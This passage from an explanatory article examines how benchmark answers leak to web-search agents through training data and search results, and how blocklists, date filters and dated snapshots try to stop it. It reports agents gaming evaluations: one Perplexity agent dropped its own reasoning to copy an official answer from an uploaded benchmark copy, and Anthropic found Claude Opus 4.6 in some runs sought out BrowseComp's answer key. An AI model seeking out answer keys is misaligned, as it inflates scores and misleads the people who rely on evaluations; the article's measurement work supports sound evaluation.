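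A correct indirect answer doesn't prove that the agent found the new fact on the web either. A search for British computer scientists may bring up other names, so the agent may leave Hoare out without learning that he died. A model that recommends someone 90% of the time also has a 73% chance of doing so in all three attempts, so some questions that passed the filter would have produced a correct answer without search. Correct answers to the direct questions are better evidence that the new value came from the web, because the agent has to state it.

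### How fresh questions go stale

The closed-book scores below 2% in *LiveBrowseComp* apply only to the models it tested, because later models can train on the same facts. Phukan and colleagues list a training cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, whose system card is from April. With a similar delay of about three months, a model released in December 2026 would have trained on pages from as late as September. Those pages could include the recent facts in *LiveBrowseComp*, which are from the first half of the year.

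Choosing obscure facts slows this process but doesn't stop it. A film with no votes in March may have reviews by autumn, and a vulnerability report may spread to many security sites. The published questions may also end up in training text.

RealTime QA, an older test, published new questions from weekly news quizzes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealTime QA* page now marks it as saturated, meaning that models score too high for the test to be useful in comparing them. Better search or better memory could have caused this.

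Developers of newer tests plan to replace their questions. Zhang and colleagues have committed to a new edition every quarter. Their test set covers the latest two months, and questions about older events move into the development and training sets. Each edition costs about $700 to build. *EvoBrowseComp* took about 40,000 GPU hours, and its researchers plan to update it yearly, each time first removing questions that most leading models can answer without tools. Questions that only one or two models can answer from memory would remain, giving those models an advantage.

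*LiveBrowseComp* relies on paid annotators and several rounds of checking, so it is harder to replace. No second edition or scores for newer models seem to have appeared by December 2026. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, links to a single dataset.

New editions make it harder to measure progress. If a model scores 40% on the spring questions and its successor scores 45% on the autumn ones, the successor may search better or the autumn questions may be easier. To address this, SciConBench, a benchmark on health and medicine, combines a fixed core set with monthly panels of new questions. Its developers test each new model on the core set and on up to four of the latest panels. Models that take the same panel can be compared on recent material. The core set allows comparisons over a longer period, but it gradually becomes a static benchmark.

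Old questions can still be useful if researchers repeat the closed-book test with each new model. If the score on the same 335 questions rose from below 2% to 15%, the increase would show roughly how many more questions the newer model could answer from memory. Researchers could then drop those questions before comparing the models' scores with tools.

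## When the agent retrieves the benchmark's own answers

An agent can get an answer from the web without showing any ability to search, because the page it came from may be a copy of the test. Suppose an agent looking for the 1990s television series searches for a few clues and finds a file that lists BrowseComp questions with their answers. It gives the right title without checking any cast lists. Researchers call this search-time contamination. The agent couldn't do the same for an ordinary user, whose question has no answer key on the web.

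Test items can also leak into a model's training data. *Glasseek* (2026), a guide to training and testing search agents, calls this internal leakage and calls leaks on web pages external leakage. The two affect a closed-book test in opposite ways. A model that memorised the answers in training can give them without tools, which raises its closed-book score and lowers its search gain. An agent that copies them from a web page can't do so once researchers remove its tools, so its search gain goes up. As before, let *R*, *C*, *D* and *L* be the numbers of correct answers from recall, recall with confirmation, discovery and leaked pages. If the closed-book test catches every recalled answer and no others, the search gain on *N* questions is

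$$\frac{R + C + D + L}{N} - \frac{R + C}{N} = \frac{D + L}{N}$$

The test therefore counts a copied answer as if the agent had discovered it.

A benchmark's answers can leak much more into search results than into training data, or the reverse. Dammu looked for questions that appeared together with their answers, first in C4, a public collection of web text that stood in for training data, and then in ordinary search results. The rates were 2.6% in C4 and 9.2% in search results for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and 4.2% and 1.8% for FreshQA. Dammu treats these rates as lower bounds because the method misses paraphrases, but it also flags some legitimate evidence. One match for a question about the shortest war in history was the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article on the Anglo-Zanzibar War, which a good search agent should find.

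### Scale AI's study

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They ran three Perplexity agents on HLE, SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They flagged a question if the agent had retrieved a Hugging Face page whose address contained the benchmark's name.

The three agents each retrieved the benchmark's own answers on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0 to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions, and 1.9 to 4.2% of GPQA attempts. In one HLE run, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, found the official one in a copy of the benchmark that a third party had uploaded, and gave that instead.

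On HLE, the agents were more accurate on the flagged questions, by over 10 percentage points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. But those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Because they make up so little of HLE, that would lower the overall score by no more than about half a point.

On GPQA, the agents had done no better on flagged questions than on the rest. But when Sonar Deep Research answered the same questions again without access to Hugging Face, it did worse on the flagged ones than before, an effect the first comparison had not shown.

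The half-point estimate covers only Hugging Face, and even there the check was crude. It searched page addresses rather than their contents, and the string it used for HLE, "hle", would also match an address containing "athlete". Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the check would have cleared them even if they had copied answers from other sites.

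### Three grades of leakage

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at what the pages contained. They distinguish three grades:

- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include an address that points to a benchmark, a data-sharing site or an exam site.
- Question-context leakage: the agent retrieves the question's wording or the passage behind it, but not the answer.
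- Explicit answer leakage: the agent retrieves the question and its answer together.

An agent called Tongyi DeepResearch answered six sets of medical questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro judged whether each page it retrieved gave away the answer. On the one set checked against human labels, the judge found 83.3% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms.

| Question set | Questions | Explicit answer leakage | Score without search | Score with search |
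|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.47% | 87.34% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 91.96% | 94.86% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.15% | 76.17% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.00% | 91.28% |
| HLE, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.44% | 24.83% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.45% | 40.61% |

A leaked answer can turn at most one wrong answer into a right one, so the detected leaks can't have added more points than the leakage rate. On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by about 12 points, and explicit leaks account for less than one of those points. On MedMCQA, they could account for the whole gain of 15 points, but probably account for much less. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and about 85% of the others, so if the two groups were equally hard, the leaks added around 2.5 points.

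Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, on HLE. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.83% and its score of 20.78% on the 77 questions with no leakage of any grade. The difference is weak evidence of inflation. The judge found explicit leaks on only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points. The rest comes from questions where the agent saw a suspicious address or the question's wording, and these may have been easier to begin with. With so few questions, the difference could also be due to chance. Across the six sets, questions with metadata leakage had higher scores in four and lower scores in two, so seeing a suspicious address doesn't reliably help.

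Wang and colleagues also tracked the agent's provisional answers during each run. On MedMCQA, 19% were right when the agent retrieved a leaked answer, and 79% were right one step later. The true increase is probably smaller, because a step with no provisional answer counted as wrong. Still, the increase suggests that the agent often adopted the leaked answer. In one run, the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and dropped its earlier line of reasoning.

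### Seeing an answer without needing it

Other agents may see a leaked answer that they could have given anyway. Wang and colleagues ran Gemini Deep Research on 100 MedQA questions, and on 60 of them it visited a page that contained both the question and the answer. It got 99 of the 100 right. With search turned off it got 97 right, so it missed at most three of those 60, and the leaks made little difference to its score. The model may have memorised some of the answers in training, since MedQA dates from 2021, or it may know the medicine.

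Anthropic more directly measured the difference between seeing a leaked answer and needing it. In March 2026, the company revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 after improving how it detects improper solutions. It had tested a multi-agent version, in which one copy of the model assigns research to others, on all 1,266 BrowseComp questions. The new method flagged 11 of the correct answers. In a few runs, the model had sought out the benchmark's answer key.

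Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The agent again answered eight correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a loss of three questions. Marking all 11 wrong, on the assumption that every exposed answer depended on the leak, would have lowered the score to 85.94%, a correction nearly four times as large.

The company did use that stricter method for the single-agent version. It marked three newly flagged answers wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes a similar revision. The multi-agent score fell from 82.62% to 82.07% after the new method flagged 11 answers. That is a drop of seven questions, so only about four of the 11 seem to have stayed correct. Sonnet may have relied on the leaked answers more than Opus did, but 11 questions per model are too few to be sure.

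A rerun is a better control than a flag, but the result of a single rerun is hard to interpret. The eight answers that Opus got right again may have come from ordinary searching, from memory, or from a leaked copy that the new blocklist missed. It may have missed the other three by chance rather than because leaks were blocked, since answers vary from run to run. If Opus had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly with or without the leaks, it would miss about two of the 11 on average. Several reruns of each question would give a better estimate, and closed-book runs would show how many of the eight answers the model could recall.

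### Blocklists and fixed corpora

A blocklist stops the agent's tools from returning pages at certain addresses. It prevents leaks from those pages, but not from others, and it doesn't affect the model's memory.

The copies are hard to list because they are spread over many sites. Dammu's matches came from Hugging Face, Wikipedia, Quora, research papers and the SQuAD project's own site, among others. One research paper reproduces a HotpotQA question about a stabbing at a 1969 rock concert, along with its answer. Blocking Wikipedia or every site that hosts research papers would also remove pages an agent needs for honest searching. Some benchmark developers add a marker string to their data so that others can filter out copies, but Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA from which third parties had removed the string.

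Developers therefore often check the records of runs as well. *Glasseek* blocks dataset pages and any address containing a benchmark's name. Its software then flags suspicious queries and page requests, and a language model checks whether the returned text closely matches the test question. The leaks the paper describes include records of earlier agents solving the same questions, so publishing an agent's runs can contaminate later tests.

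For HLE, Anthropic used a blocklist and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript. Staff checked the transcripts that Sonnet flagged and marked the confirmed cases wrong. A better detector later found three more cases, which lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

A fixed corpus, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, removes leaked answers more thoroughly if its builders kept copies of the test out of it. Nobody can add a new copy later, and researchers can search the whole collection for old ones. The agent can still answer from memory, however.

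### Date filters and dated snapshots

Researchers can also try to let the agent search the wider web and hide only the pages that appeared after the benchmark. The easiest way is to use a search engine's date filter, but these filters are unreliable. Much of the evidence for this comes from forecasting, where researchers test models on past events and have to hide what happened next.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for material on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, limiting results to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

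Later information got through on pages with earlier dates. A missile-tracking page first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article had a box of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the year of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast the outcomes of 93 yes-or-no questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, where $o_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

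$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 when given pages with no later information and 0.108 when given pages with major later information. The researchers chose only questions for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

This makes one of Han and colleagues' other results hard to interpret. When they used Perplexity's date filter to hide pages dated after each benchmark's release, the agents' scores fell on HLE and SimpleQA. The filter relies on page metadata for dates, so it may have missed some copies of the benchmarks. It also hid legitimate new pages that could have helped the agents. The fall could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of leaks.

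A dated snapshot avoids most of these problems by storing the text of pages as they stood on a certain day. In *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), agents working on 26 engineering tasks could search only a snapshot from 1 October 2026, before the tasks became public. Some agents searched for solutions to the benchmark and found none.

Cole and colleagues also checked the snapshot service by looking for 1,100 items created after various cutoff dates. It returned none of them. Of 600 search sessions about research papers and code libraries, four returned material that was too new or that the researchers couldn't date.

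A model then forecast 150 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting market whose prices reflect traders' estimates of how likely an event is. With snapshot pages, the model did about as well as the market price on the cutoff date. With only a filter on publication dates, it beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score. The extra accuracy most likely came from later information in the filtered pages, since the model's memory was the same in both conditions. Matching the market doesn't prove that the snapshot was free of leaks, though, because a few leaks could have raised a weaker forecaster to the market's level.

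Even a clean snapshot can reveal later information through the order of its results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that Google uses its current algorithm to rank results even when a search is limited to pages from 2022. Cole and colleagues found that their snapshot slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search does.

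*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) keeps the live web and uses a language model to block pages that are too new or that reveal the answer. This suits forecasting, where the agent should never see the outcome. It would be harder to use with BrowseComp, because the page the agent is supposed to find also reveals the answer. The filter would have to block a copy of the question about the television series but let the cast list through.

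Date filters, snapshots, blocklists and fixed corpora change only the pages an agent can retrieve, so they don't stop it from answering from memory. Cole and colleagues reviewed 180 ideas that agents had retrieved from the web and used in their final work. The same model had also come up with 132 of these ideas in runs without search.
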